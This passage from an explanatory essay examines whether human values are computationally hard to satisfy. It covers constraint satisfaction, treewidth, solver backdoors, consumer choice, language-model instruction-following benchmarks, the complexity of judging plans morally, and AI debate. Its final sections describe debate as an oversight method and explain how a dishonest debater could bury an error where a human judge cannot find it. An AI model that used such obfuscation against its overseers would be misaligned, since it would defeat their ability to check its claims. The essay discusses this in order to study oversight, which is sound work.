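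The reason is that an algorithm's worst instance always has a short description, "the first instance of size *n* on which this algorithm is slowest". Its short description gives it a relatively high probability, so it dominates the average. Li and Vitanyi's example is Quicksort, which sorts shuffled lists quickly but, in its simplest form, is slow on lists already in order. Ordered lists are a tiny share of all lists, but they have short descriptions and turn up often in practice.

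This is the best formal support available for the author's suspicion that values nobody chose adversarially might still be hard to satisfy, but I would be wary of relying on it.

The constant factor shrinks exponentially with the length of the description, so it can be extremely small. Finding the slowest instance also requires running the algorithm on every instance of that size, which would take too long for any natural process.

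In *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions*, Antunes and Fortnow (2005) therefore counted only descriptions that a computer can unpack quickly. They showed that, under a reasonable hardness assumption, the resulting distribution is universal among those that an efficient process can sample from. This distribution better models a world in which physics and history generate the instances, provided that they do so efficiently relative to the instances' size.

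That condition may not hold for human values. Goldberg and colleagues explain that if the whole polynomial hierarchy is easy on average, an instance *x* takes roughly 2 to the power *d*(*x*) steps to solve. Here *d*(*x*) is how much longer the shortest description of *x* becomes if it must unpack quickly, given access to a solver for problems in the hierarchy. This difference is small for most instances and large only for those with a short description that takes a very long time to unpack.

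Arbital's hypothetical machine, which identifies human values by re-running evolution until a species resembles humanity, is a description of this kind. If it is even roughly right, human values could be among the rare instances that an average-case guarantee does not cover, even though no one chose them to be difficult. But the formula gives only an upper limit on the time required. A list of house colours could also come from a short program that runs for a billion years, and the painter would still finish in a million steps once the list existed.

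## Structure that makes real instances easier

The painter's list of a million colours is easy to satisfy whatever process produced it, because the colour of one house doesn't affect the colour of any other. Most real problems are more complicated, but many have some regularity that a fast method can use. If human values also have such a regularity, an AI system may never face the difficulty that the worst-case theorems describe.

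### Which kinds of constraint appear

In 1978 Thomas Schaefer classified every constraint satisfaction problem with yes-or-no variables. Each problem is defined by a fixed list of permitted constraint types, such as "not both of these two". An instance can contain any number of constraints of those types, on any variables. The problem is in P if all the types on its list fit the same row of this table, and NP-complete if no single row fits them all.

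| Every constraint on the list | A quick method |
|---|---|
| Holds when every answer is no | Answer no throughout |
| Holds when every answer is yes | Answer yes throughout |
| Breaks down into conditions on one or two variables | Follow chains of consequences, as with the host's two tables |
| Breaks down into rules like "if all of these, then that" or "not all of these" | Start with no throughout, and change an answer to yes only when a rule forces it |
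| Is the mirror image of the row above, with yes and no exchanged | Start with yes throughout |
| Breaks down into equations like "an odd number of these" | Gaussian elimination |

Suppose a town council has to decide which of many projects to build. It can meet any number of demands like "build at least one of these three" by building everything, or any number like "don't build both of these two" by building nothing. But if residents make both kinds of demand, deciding whether any plan meets them all is NP-complete. People do make both kinds, such as wanting a doctor in at least one of the nearby clinics and not wanting a nightclub beside the hospital. The form of human demands therefore doesn't make the search easy.

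Tomás Feder and Moshe Vardi conjectured in the 1990s that the same sharp division holds when variables have any fixed number of options. *Constraint Satisfaction Problem Dichotomy for Finite Templates* (2017) recounts that Andrei Bulatov settled the case of three options and others got as far as seven. In 2017 Bulatov, in *A dichotomy theorem for nonuniform CSPs*, and Dmitriy Zhuk, in *A Proof of the CSP Dichotomy Conjecture*, independently proved the whole conjecture. Zhuk shortened the argument in *A simplified proof of the CSP Dichotomy Conjecture and XY-symmetric operations* (2024). The theorem is surprising because, if P differs from NP, NP also contains problems of intermediate difficulty, yet none of them is a CSP with a fixed list of constraint types.

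Roughly speaking, a list of conditions is easy to satisfy when some rule combines several solutions into a new one. Majority voting is such a rule when the variables are yes-or-no and each condition involves two of them. It takes any three solutions and gives each variable the answer that at least two of them give it. If the result had a forbidden pair of answers, at least two of the three solutions would contain the first answer and at least two would contain the second. One solution would then contain both, which is impossible. Three-colouring, which is NP-complete, has no comparable rule.

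The results above concern meeting every demand. Far fewer kinds of demands are easy to handle when the aim is to do as well as possible, as Max-Cut shows. Choosing the best salad from a salad bar stays easy if pairs of ingredients can earn bonuses but not penalties, because a standard method for finding the minimum cut that splits a network in two also finds the best salad. Human values include many such bonuses. Health, for example, makes most other good things better. But they also include penalties, since two holidays in the same week are worth less than the sum of their separate values.

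### How the constraints connect

Even the hard types of constraint are easy to handle if they link variables in a simple enough pattern. Suppose the council's row of sites for schools, workshops and parks has grown from three to 30. Each site has its own worth for each use, and no workshop may stand next to a school. There are 3³⁰ possible plans, or about 2 × 10¹⁴, but the council can find the best one in a single pass along the row. At each site, it records the best total so far for plans ending in each of the three uses.

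| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth here of a school, workshop, park | 5, 6, 1 | 7, 2, 3 | 2, 8, 4 |
| Best total ending in a school | 5 | 12 | 14 |
| Best total ending in a workshop | 6 | 8 | 17 |
| Best total ending in a park | 1 | 9 | 16 |

A workshop on site 3 needs a workshop or a park on site 2, so the best total is 9 + 8 = 17. The council can discard every other plan that ends with a workshop on site 3, because all plans that end this way allow the same choices for the remaining sites.

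The plan worth 17 is workshop–park–workshop, which has no school. To guarantee at least one school and one workshop, the council keeps separate records for plans that so far have only a school, only a workshop, both or neither. That makes at most eight records per site and fewer than 600 additions for the whole row. With 60 sites, the number of plans rises to about 4 × 10²⁸, but the work only doubles. A requirement that covers every site adds little work here because a short note can summarise how far a plan has met it. A requirement that a language survive can be handled the same way, by recording whether anyone so far speaks it.

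*Treewidth* measures how far a network is from this simple shape. Sort the variables into overlapping groups and arrange the groups as a tree, so that the variables in each constraint appear together in some group, and all the groups containing a given variable are connected. The treewidth is the size of the largest group minus one, for the arrangement that makes this number smallest. A row has treewidth 1, because each group needs only two neighbouring sites. For *n* variables with *d* options each and treewidth *w*, a pass through the tree takes roughly

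n × dʷ⁺¹

steps, once someone has found the arrangement.

A square town of 30 by 30 sites has treewidth 30. A pass across the map must keep a record for every way of using the last 30 sites. This takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ steps, or 18 years at a billion steps a second. That is far fewer steps than checking all 10⁴²⁹ possible plans, but it is still too slow, and the time triples with each extra row of width.

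Human values probably have a large treewidth. If each person's welfare depended on just three others chosen at random from the world's population, the treewidth would almost certainly be a fixed fraction of that population. Real ties cluster in families and towns, which lowers the treewidth, but many people also have relatives, colleagues and customers far away.

Direct evidence is scarce. Economists usually assume that preferences are *separable*, meaning they split into parts that can be studied one at a time, such as groceries apart from other spending or this year apart from next. In *Testing for separability is hard* (2014), Federico Echenique observes that economists virtually never test this assumption, and argues that no practical test for large data sets can exist because deciding whether purchases fit separable preferences is computationally hard.

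### A few decisive variables

A problem with a tangled network may still become easy once a solver settles a few of its variables. Williams, Gomes and Selman (2003), in *Backdoors To Typical Case Complexity*, proposed this as an explanation for why programs solve many large practical problems despite the worst-case theorems. Their definitions use a *sub-solver*, a polynomial-time method that either settles an instance or stops without an answer. A *backdoor* is a set of variables for which at least one choice of options lets the sub-solver find a solution. In a *strong* backdoor, every choice lets it either find a solution or prove that none remains.

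To measure backdoors, Williams and colleagues modified a solver to record the fewest variables it had to set before simple deductions supplied the rest.

| Instance | Variables | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics planning | 6,783 | 12 |
| An adder circuit | 8,704 | 53 |
| A processor pipeline | 7,736 | 23 |
| Two quasigroup (Latin square) puzzles | 1,235 and 1,597 | 14 and 15 |

Twelve yes-or-no variables have only 4,096 combinations, so anyone who knew the 12 in the logistics problem could solve it almost at once. But there are about 2 × 10³⁷ ways to choose 12 variables from 6,783, and finding a small backdoor is itself a hard problem in general. Williams and colleagues proved that the whole search takes polynomial time if a heuristic is good enough at guessing which variables matter and the backdoor grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of variables. Their experiment covered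 only a handful of solvable instances, which existing programs could already handle. Random 3-SAT instances don't seem to have small backdoors.

Knowing the backdoor may not help either. *Existence versus Exploitation* (2017) describes formulas in which a backdoor is easy to find but its variables are hard to set correctly. These backdoors have to be fairly large, because a solver can try every combination of values for a small one.

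In the model of human values as a CSP, the AI system's own actions are an obvious backdoor because they determine everything else. But even a year of daily choices gives far too many combinations to try. A small backdoor would have to consist of a few decisions that settle nearly everything else, such as where people live or how they produce energy. That is plausible for some purposes, since a town's layout constrains much of what happens there, but less plausible for friendships, careers and raising children.

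### Local physics and practical solvers

A commenter in the 2015 discussion gave a more general reason for optimism. Because physics is local, the commenter wrote, the networks in real problems sit in ordinary space, link each point to only a few others and are often planar. A solver can exploit this structure, so hardness results about abstract networks should seldom matter in practice. Another participant replied that many problems with local constraints are still hard. The travelling salesman problem, for example, concerns distances between towns, and versions of it come up in circuit board design. Related network layout problems come up in chip and compiler design, where hard instances do occur.

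Local constraints alone don't make exact solutions easy to find. In Levin's tiling problem, each tile touches only its neighbours, yet no problem in NP is harder on average. 3-SAT also remains NP-complete when the network of variables and constraints can be drawn on a flat page without crossing lines. Local rules can even describe a working computer, so they can express anything a computer can calculate.

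Locality sometimes makes exact solutions easier to find, but it helps much more with near-best ones. Max-Cut can be solved in polynomial time on flat networks, which can be drawn without any lines crossing. If the hostilities among the evacuees formed such a network, the rescuer could find the best way to divide them in polynomial time. For many other problems on flat networks, Brenda Baker's technique finds solutions within any chosen percentage of the optimum.

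Suppose a town has 1,000 by 1,000 sites, the same rule about noise, and no use with negative value. The council turns every tenth row into parks, which are compatible with everything. It can do this in ten ways, depending on where it starts, and in at least one of them the converted rows account for no more than a tenth of the best plan's value. The parks separate strips nine sites deep, and the council can find the best plan for each strip in a pass along it that needs at most 3⁹ = 19,683 records at a time. The best of the ten results is therefore worth at least 90% of the optimum. An AI system could use the same idea more widely by keeping parts of the world independent and planning each one separately, but it would lose whatever value lies in their interaction.

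However, people's values need not depend on physical distance. Two evacuees may be hostile to each other because of something that happened a thousand miles away, and people who demand equality compare people who will never meet. The commenter's argument applies to the constraints that represent the laws of nature, but to values only so far as people care about what is near them.

Practical results also give the optimists some support. By 2003, according to Williams and colleagues, programs for satisfiability problems could handle instances from planning and hardware verification with up to a million variables and five million constraints. In 2006, a team including David Applegate, Robert Bixby, Vašek Chvátal and William Cook finished proving that a tour of 85,900 points from a chip was the shortest possible. This was a large instance of the sort the reply was about. The proof took more than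 a century of processor time, spread over many machines. A heuristic had already found the tour, so someone who only wanted a short route would not have needed the proof.

These successes come from problems that engineers created, and engineers build chips from separate modules partly so that they can understand and check them. The same kind of program can fail on much smaller problems, such as putting 41 families into 40 homes, one family per home, with the demands written as simple yes-or-no conditions. A person can see that this is impossible by counting the homes, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the form of reasoning behind standard solvers needs exponentially more steps to show it as the numbers grow. Scarcity, the first premise of the 2015 argument, can thus make a particular method fail without making the problem hard.

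### Shoppers as a test case

Economics studies a version of the question that is closer to actual human preferences. A consumer with a fixed income wants the best combination of goods she can afford. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2021), in *The complexity of the consumer problem*, showed that finding that combination is NP-hard when goods are indivisible. In their simplest version, she wants to be able to make calls, send texts, read email, play music and so on. Each device has a price and some of these functions, and the problem is to decide whether she can afford a set of devices that covers them all.

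Their more general version describes her utility by a formula. For the devices, the formula can count how many of the purchased products have each function and multiply the counts. The result is at least 1 if every function is present and 0 if any is missing. The difficulty depends on her having to buy whole devices. If she could buy fractions of them, the logarithm of this formula would have no false peaks, and standard methods would find its maximum quickly.

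The hardness result also requires the number of separate wants to grow along with the number of products. With six functions, there are only 64 combinations a set of devices might cover, so the shopper can go through a catalogue of 10,000 products in about 640,000 steps, keeping the cheapest way found so far to cover each combination. Even with a fixed list of values like Frankena's, the number of wants grows with the population, because each person's health or friendship is a separate want.

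Gilboa and colleagues consider the objection that a consumer has only one utility function, which might be easy to maximise. Someone who cares about a single product has no difficulty, and people might have evolved the ability to satisfy the preferences they evolved to have. They answer that new products keep appearing, so the consumer has to redefine the function over new sets of goods. This resembles the rescuer's case, in which the values stay fixed while the situation varies. Their answer shows that no quick method works for every possible market, but not that maximising utility is hard in ordinary markets.

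Gilboa and colleagues' main illustration is John, who spends a little over $3 a day on coffee and a newspaper and believes he can't afford a car. A friend, Mary, points out that giving up both would cover the $99 a month for a small one. John already knew the prices but had never considered that combination, and he recognised its merits at once. The authors suggest that this is why people copy one another's purchases, and why they divide their income into budgets for housing, food and entertainment before choosing particular goods. Budgets turn one large search into many small ones, but they can produce odd results. For example, a person might buy something as a birthday present that they would refuse to buy on an ordinary day.

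They also argue that wealth makes the problem harder. A graduate student living on $25,000 a year has few choices after rent and food, and can plausibly compare them all. When she becomes a professor with a much larger income, she has too many options to imagine. This is nearly the reverse of the 2015 post's first premise, that scarcity causes the difficulty. She may be further from her best possible budget than she was as a student, but she is not worse off, because at the same prices she can still buy whatever she bought then.

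Settling for an adequate combination doesn't remove the difficulty in general. *The complexity of choice and loss aversion* proves that finding a set of indivisible goods above a given threshold is also NP-complete. *Market Equilibrium May Require Complexity*, however, treats the consumer's problem as a knapsack problem, which is one of the easier NP-hard problems. This model fits when each good's value doesn't depend on what else is in the basket.

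Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman reached a very different result in *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics* (2010). They showed that nobody can tell from a record of purchases that a consumer was solving a hard problem. If any utility function explains the record, so does one that is easy to maximise, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps is polynomial in the number of quantities involved, however large the prices are.

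For divisible goods, a construction by the economist Sydney Afriat shows why easy functions are available. Suppose that on occasion *t* the consumer bought the bundle *x*ₜ at prices *p*ₜ. If her purchases are consistent, there are numbers *U*ₜ and *λ*ₜ, with each *λ*ₜ above 0, for which the following function explains them all:

u(x) = the smallest, over all *t*, of Uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (x − xₜ)

Each purchase sets an upper bound on utility that rises linearly with the quantities in the bundle *x*, and the utility of *x* is the smallest of these bounds. Maximising this utility within a budget is a linear program, which computers solve quickly.

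The theorem of Echenique, Golovin and Wierman means that shopping records can't show that human preferences are computationally hard to satisfy. The records can't show that the preferences are easy to satisfy either, because a utility function fitted to the records may be wrong about choices the consumer never faced. An economist can use the most convenient function that fits the data, but an AI system with a complete value specification has to use the true one.

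Real purchase records may also contain contradictions, which no utility function can explain. Boodaghians and Vetta (2015), in *Testing Consumer Rationality using Perfect Graphs and Oriented Discs*, studied the smallest number of purchases one must delete to make a record consistent. Finding this number takes polynomial time with two goods but is NP-complete with three, which they prove by a reduction from planar 3-SAT. Here too, the difficulty lies in inferring preferences from behaviour, which a complete specification makes unnecessary.

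### Language models given many constraints at once

*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) also measured how many constraints a language model can satisfy at once, using 1,000 logic puzzles. Each puzzle has a row of two to six houses whose occupants differ in two to six attributes, such as name, drink and hobby. Clues like "the person who likes milk is Eric" determine a unique arrangement. With *N* houses and *M* attributes there are (*N*!)ᴹ possible arrangements, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ for the largest puzzles. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that each of four models of the time solved completely.

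| Possible arrangements | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10³ | 97.2 | 98.4 | 84.7 | 81.3 |
| 10³ to 10⁶ | 92.1 | 95.7 | 28.9 | 22.5 |
| 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | 78.0 | 73.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Over 10¹⁰ | 42.5 | 28.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The two models on the left were trained to reason at length before answering. Puzzles of this kind are NP-complete when the number of houses can grow, and Lin and colleagues call the fall in accuracy a "curse of complexity". But Z3, an ordinary constraint solver, could easily solve every puzzle in the set. Lin and colleagues ran it 32 times on each puzzle to count how often it had to backtrack. The low scores show how well the models searched, and an AI system that passed the clues to Z3 would have avoided the fall in accuracy.

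*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025) shows the same distinction even more clearly. In its test, 20 models had to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. These demands barely interact, so the task is closer to a set of independent choices than to graph colouring. Even so, the best models included only 68% of the words when there were 500. According to Kutomanov's summary in *Instruction Capacity* (2026), some reasoning models were almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then declined quickly, while others lost accuracy steadily or dropped off early.

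A year later, Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, informally reran the test. Its *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) reports that current models included all 500 words, so Arize raised the number. GPT-5.5 still included 99% of the words at 5,000, despite a dip at 4,000, while DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half at 2,000. The task of including 500 words was the same in both years, so the improvement must have come from the models.

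Longer lists of simple words represent only some kinds of demand. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between one and 12 constraints on a short text. A typical task was to write an essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, using certain words and avoiding the letter "e". A program checked every answer, and all the prompts used for the main scores could be satisfied. GPT-5.5 did best, but once there were seven constraints, it met all of them less than half the time. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three constraints or fewer.

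Vasileva found that failures on different constraints were nearly independent. A model that meets each constraint 90% of the time would therefore meet seven together only about 48% of the time, even if no constraint made another harder. Planning the answer first didn't help, and correcting it afterwards or taking the best of five attempts let models meet only one or two more constraints. This suggests that the failures come more from lapses in execution than from a search that has become too large.

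Other tests from 2026 use rules that a simple program could follow perfectly. Kutomanov asked GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, to replace listed words in a meaningless text. The model could handle about 37 replacement rules at 95% accuracy. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) varied the number of rules from 10 to 160, and Kutomanov reports that by 80 rules, nearly every answer from each of the five models broke at least one rule.

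Computational complexity concerns the best possible method as instances grow without limit, whereas these experiments measure particular programs on instances of fixed sizes. Their scores therefore can't support or refute the 2015 argument, however low or high they are. Only one figure in Vasileva's study describes the constraints themselves. Her program for building prompts rejected incompatible combinations, and at 12 constraints it rejected about 98% of those it drew, although people can easily satisfy most of the 36 constraint types individually.

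## Whether judging outcomes is harder than finding them

A short program can quickly check whether an essay has three paragraphs and avoids the letter "e", even if the essay took a long time to write. The definition of NP requires this kind of check, since it must be possible to confirm a solution in polynomial time. The 2015 post expresses doubt that human values allow such checks, and suggests that it is easier to tell whether an operating system is fast than whether a universe is "just".

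One difficulty with justice is that people disagree about what it is. A complete value specification removes that difficulty but leaves *evaluation*, which means computing how well a given outcome meets the specification. How much computation this takes depends more on the property being evaluated than on the size of the outcome. Suppose the specification measured injustice by adding up the differences in income between every two people. The world has far too many pairs of people to go through one by one, but a computer that first sorts the incomes can get the same total from one pass down the list. Sorting eight billion incomes takes about 2.6 × 10¹¹ comparisons, or a few minutes at a billion comparisons per second.

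Suppose instead that a just division of goods had to be *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other division would make someone better off and nobody worse off. If the goods are indivisible, no quick method can always tell whether a division is Pareto efficient unless P equals NP, even when each person's benefit is the sum of what their goods are worth to them. The judge has to show that none of the other divisions is an improvement. Operating systems also have some properties that are easy to check and others that are hard. We can time how fast one starts with a stopwatch, but no method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever freeze.

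### Judging a plan by six moral principles

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, studied how much computation it takes to judge the plans of an automated planner, a program that finds a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Their model describes the world with variables that each have finitely many options, and a *state* is a choice of one option for every variable. The planner can use an action when the action's preconditions hold, and the action then changes some of the variables. Events outside the planner's control happen at fixed times. Each action and each fact has a number for how good or bad it is, and a state's value is the sum of the numbers for the facts that hold in it.

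The trolley problem, a thought experiment by the philosopher Philippa Foot, illustrates the model. A runaway tram is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. The model assigns 5 if the five live and −5 if they die, and 1 if the one man lives and −1 if he dies. Pulling the lever leads to a state worth 5 − 1 = 4, and doing nothing leads to one worth 1 − 5 = −4. In a second version, the only way to save the five is to push a big man off a footbridge into the tram's path. The final states have the same values as before, but the act of pushing has a value of −1.

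Lindner and colleagues define six principles for judging a plan. The table shows the verdict under each principle in the two cases, and how hard it is to compute such verdicts in general.

| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Pull the lever? | Push the man? | Cost of judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | None of its actions is bad in itself | Yes | No | Linear time |
| Do no harm | Skipping some of its actions would not have prevented any harm in the final state | No | No | co-NP-complete |
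| Do no instrumental harm | No harm in the final state is a means to the goal | Yes | No | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | It passes the tests of deontology and of no instrumental harm, its goal includes something good and nothing bad, and its final state has a positive value | Yes | No | co-NP-complete |
| Asimov's law | No other plan would have prevented any harm in the final state | No | No | PSPACE-complete |
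| Utilitarianism | No reachable state is better than its final state | Yes | Yes | PSPACE-complete |

Asimov's law also forbids the bystander from doing nothing, because pulling the lever would have saved the five people. It permits no plan in either trolley case.

The class *co-NP* contains the yes-or-no problems whose *no* answers have a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. If a plan breaks the do-no-harm principle, a critic can prove it by naming a harm and a list of actions without which the harm would not have occurred. Nobody knows of a comparably short proof that a plan is permissible. A plan with 20 actions has more than a million shortened versions, and any of them might have avoided a harm that the full plan causes.

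Testing whether something was a means to a plan's goal can require removing different combinations of actions. Lindner and colleagues give the example of someone who needs to see an object in a room lit by an electric lamp and a candle. Removing either light alone makes no difference, so only removing both shows that the light was a means to the goal. Removing every action of one kind can also fail as a test. If a plan presses a light switch twice, removing both presses doesn't change the light's final state, but removing one does.

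The proof that such judgments are hard uses the town council's problem of pleasing residents who each have three wishes. Each early action in the plan settles one project, and the last action causes a harm. The harm would have been avoided only if the planner had left out the last action and the remaining projects had pleased every resident. To show that the plan is permissible, one must therefore show that no choice of projects pleases everyone.

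The computational difficulty shown in the table increases with the range of alternatives the judge has to consider. Under deontology, the judge considers no alternatives, so one pass through the plan is enough. Under the three principles about harm and means, the judge considers altered versions of the same plan. Under Asimov's law and utilitarianism, the judge considers every possible plan.

### Where the utilitarian cost comes from

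The hardness proof for utilitarianism starts with any planning puzzle, such as a warehouse in which a robot has to push crates aside to reach an exit. It adds two buttons, each worth one point, and gives nothing else any value. The robot can press the first button at any time, but the second works only after the robot has solved the puzzle. The task is then to judge the plan "press the first button and stop".

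The plan scores 1, which is easy to check. But it is permissible exactly when the puzzle has no solution, because a robot that solved the puzzle could press both buttons and score 2. Anyone who could quickly judge whether one-step plans like this are permissible could also quickly decide whether any given planning puzzle has a solution, which is a PSPACE-complete problem.

Judging a plan is hard only when the judge must show that no reachable state is better. To score a plan, the judge simulates it and adds up the values of the facts in the final state. To check whether the plan beats doing nothing, the judge also simulates doing nothing and compares the totals. The double-effect principle requires only that the final state have a positive value, which Lindner and colleagues note is quick to check. Proving that a plan is the best means repeating the planner's whole search, so judging is then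 as hard as finding the best plan, but no harder.

An AI system searching for a good outcome needs the scores, but it doesn't need a proof that nothing better exists. On this model, the assumption behind NP, that a proposed answer can be checked quickly, holds for the question "is this outcome good enough?" but fails for "is this outcome the best?"

A plan can be hard to check because it can be far longer than the description of the problem it solves. The rules of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle fit on a card, but moving 64 discs takes at least 2⁶⁴ − 1 moves, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A complete list of moves would prove that the puzzle has a solution, but nobody could read it. If plans are limited to polynomially many steps, the question of whether a good enough plan exists is back in NP.

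The model also makes scoring easy by assumption. Each score depends on values assigned to individual facts about the final state, not on how the plan reached that state, unless the modeller adds variables that record what happened on the way. Scoring would still take little computation if the model included bonuses and penalties for pairs of facts. But even a single score could take a lot of computation if the specification required comparing an outcome with every alternative, as one based on Pareto efficiency would.

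### A conflicting result for deontology

Deontology appears to take little time in the table because someone has already assigned each action a number. Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, analysed the time an agent needs to satisfy a condition set for each of three ethical positions. Hedonism was the least complex, while consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, and deontology were equally complex. Stenseke and Balkenius (2022), in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, say that both require exponential time in the worst case on Reynolds's analysis, and that this conflicts with the linear-time result for deontology.

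The two results need not contradict each other, because they concern different tasks. Checking a plan against a list of forbidden actions only requires looking up each action on the list. Working out which actions belong on the list can be much harder. To apply Kant's test of whether everybody could act on the same principle, for example, someone has to predict what would happen if everybody did. A value specification might contain the list or only the rule for producing it, and how hard it is to evaluate a plan depends on which it contains.

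Stenseke and Balkenius also ran a small experiment in which using rules reduced computation. Their simulated agents repeatedly faced ten situations, each with several actions whose results had random values between −40 and 40. One agent tried every action, then compared all the recorded values each time a situation came up. Another also tried every action but compared the values only once per situation, then stored the best action as a rule. Both ended up with the best available results, but the agent with rules used a twentieth of the steps. The saving depends on meeting the same situations again, which an AI system choosing among whole futures might never do.

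### Judging plans whose results are uncertain

In the trolley case, everyone knows where the tram will go, but actions can also have random effects. In 1998 Michael Littman, Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk studied plans made of such actions. Judging one of these plans means deciding whether its probability of reaching the goal is at least a given value. If 60 independent coin tosses affect the result, events can unfold in 2⁶⁰ ways, and there may be no shortcut for counting the ones that reach the goal.

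Judging a plan that is a fixed list of steps is complete for *PP*, the class of questions that amount to asking whether more than half of all possible runs of a random process succeed. PP includes all of NP, and most theorists believe it is considerably larger. Finding a good plan of limited length is harder still, because the search has to judge each candidate in this way. If plans may contain loops, judging a plan and finding one are both PSPACE-complete.

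The assumption behind NP fails here, since even someone who has the right plan may be unable to show quickly that it meets the target. But the result concerns exact answers. A judge who simulates the plan 10,000 times can estimate its chance of success to within about one percentage point, 19 times out of 20, however many coin tosses the plan involves. The judge will then be unsure only about plans whose chance of success is very close to the target.

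Sampling works much less well when rare results matter most. Suppose a plan normally gains one unit of value but has a one-in-a-million chance of losing ten million. On average it loses about nine units. A judge who runs it 10,000 times has a 99% chance of never seeing the disaster, and would conclude that the plan always gains one. A judge who already knows how the disaster could happen can simulate those cases on purpose, but can't learn which cases to simulate from samples that don't include it.

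To simulate the future, the judge also needs to know the present. AI systems often represent uncertain knowledge with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that computing exact probabilities from evidence in such networks is NP-hard, and in 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved the same for approximate ones. Exact answers are quick to compute if the network has a small treewidth, which also makes constraint problems easier, and Dagum and Luby later found a fast approximate method for networks without extreme probabilities. It is an open question whether either condition holds in the real world, and a modeller who assumes one for convenience may get the causes wrong.

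Some machine ethicists conclude from results like these that perfect moral machines are impossible. They assume that P differs from NP and require the best answer in every case. They set aside approximate answers because someone would have to justify how close is close enough. In the simplest form of the argument, the value of a combination of actions can also be anything, like the salad customer's tastes when they follow no pattern, so the agent has to consider every combination. With ten possible actions, that means 1,023 sets, or 9,864,100 sequences if the order matters.

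A value specification that people could write down has to be more compact than that. NP-hardness still rules out a fast method that is "perfect" in the sense of finding the best plan in every situation, as the example of the rescuer's two shelters showed. No human meets that standard, and a machine could fall short of it slightly or by a lot.

### Specifications that nobody could run

Some value specifications take a lot of computation to evaluate by design. In 2012 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed one called *indirect normativity*, which specifies values through a process that would arrive at them. It begins with a mathematical description of a particular person, precise enough to define how that person would think. The person hypothetically enters a simulated environment with practically unlimited computing power and time to reflect, and at the end writes down a utility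 function. The AI system's goal is to maximise whatever function the person would write.

Nobody expects any computer to run this process. Christiano proposed that an AI system could reason about the result without computing it, as people can with numbers too large to write out. For example, the last digit of 7 raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰ is 1, because the last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the order 7, 9, 3, 1, and 10¹⁰⁰ is a multiple of four. Similarly, a system might be confident that the person would not end up favouring the death of everyone on Earth, even if it had no idea what they would decide about art or the size of the population.

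However, not every long computation has a shortcut. It has been proved unconditionally that some problems solvable in exponential time cannot be solved in polynomial time. When the person's reflections on a question would be long and finely balanced, the AI system might be able to do no better than guess. The specification would still be complete because a correct answer would exist for every outcome.

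The general method for writing a search as a constraint satisfaction problem also doesn't apply to such a specification, because it requires a computer to be able to score any outcome in polynomial time. The search would then no longer be in NP, and a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture would have no bearing on the main difficulty, which would be judging outcomes.

### Debate as a way of checking

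A judge who can't evaluate an outcome alone may be able to do it with help. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human decides which one has won. The human doesn't have to follow the whole argument, since each system has a reason to point out where the other has gone wrong.

The utilitarian question from the planning model shows how this can work. Suppose one system defends a plan and the other, the critic, claims that a better state is reachable by a route of 2⁶⁰ steps. The judge can't follow the route, so the debate goes as follows:

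1. The critic names the state at the midpoint of the route.
2. If the route doesn't exist, at least one of its two halves must be impossible. The defender picks the half to dispute.
3. The critic names the midpoint of that half, the defender again picks a half, and they continue in the same way.
4. After 60 rounds, a single step is left. The judge checks whether one action really leads from the first state to the second.

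If the route exists and the debater defending it knows it, every midpoint they name is correct and the last step holds. If it doesn't exist, a critic who chooses well which half to challenge always reaches a step that fails. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that, with perfect play on both sides, a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE this way. Without an opponent to expose errors, the same judge could settle only questions in NP. They also tested debate on images of handwritten digits, with a weak image classifier that could see only six pixels as the judge. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels.

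Perfect play is demanding because the critic has to know the route to name its midpoints, and finding the route is the hard problem that the judge was trying to avoid. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed forms of debate in which the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even if the dishonest side can take exponentially many. Their method applies to questions that a long but polynomial process of human reasoning could settle, and the judge consults human judgment on only a few points of that process. Such a debate can establish that an AI system scored an outcome correctly, but finding the best outcome still requires a search.

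A dishonest debater can also hide an error where nobody can find it, a problem that Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 as *obfuscated arguments*. Suppose a debater argues for a false conclusion in 1,000 steps that must all be right, and exactly one is wrong. The honest opponent may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to say which step is wrong. A judge who inspects a step at random will find nothing wrong 999 times out of 1,000.

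In *prover–estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2025, one system, the prover, breaks the conclusion into smaller claims. Its opponent, the estimator, gives each claim a probability instead of having to refute one. If the estimator gives each of the 1,000 steps a probability of 99.9% and treats them as independent, the whole argument has a probability of only about 37%. The prover can win by showing that the estimates are wrong, but not by relying on a flaw that neither side can locate.

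The guarantee requires arguments to be stable, so that small changes in these probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. The 1,000-step argument isn't stable, because raising each estimate from 99.9% to 99.99% lifts the total from 37% to about 90%. If the only sound case for an outcome is a long chain like this, an honest prover may be unable to win.

### Whether checking is generally easier than doing

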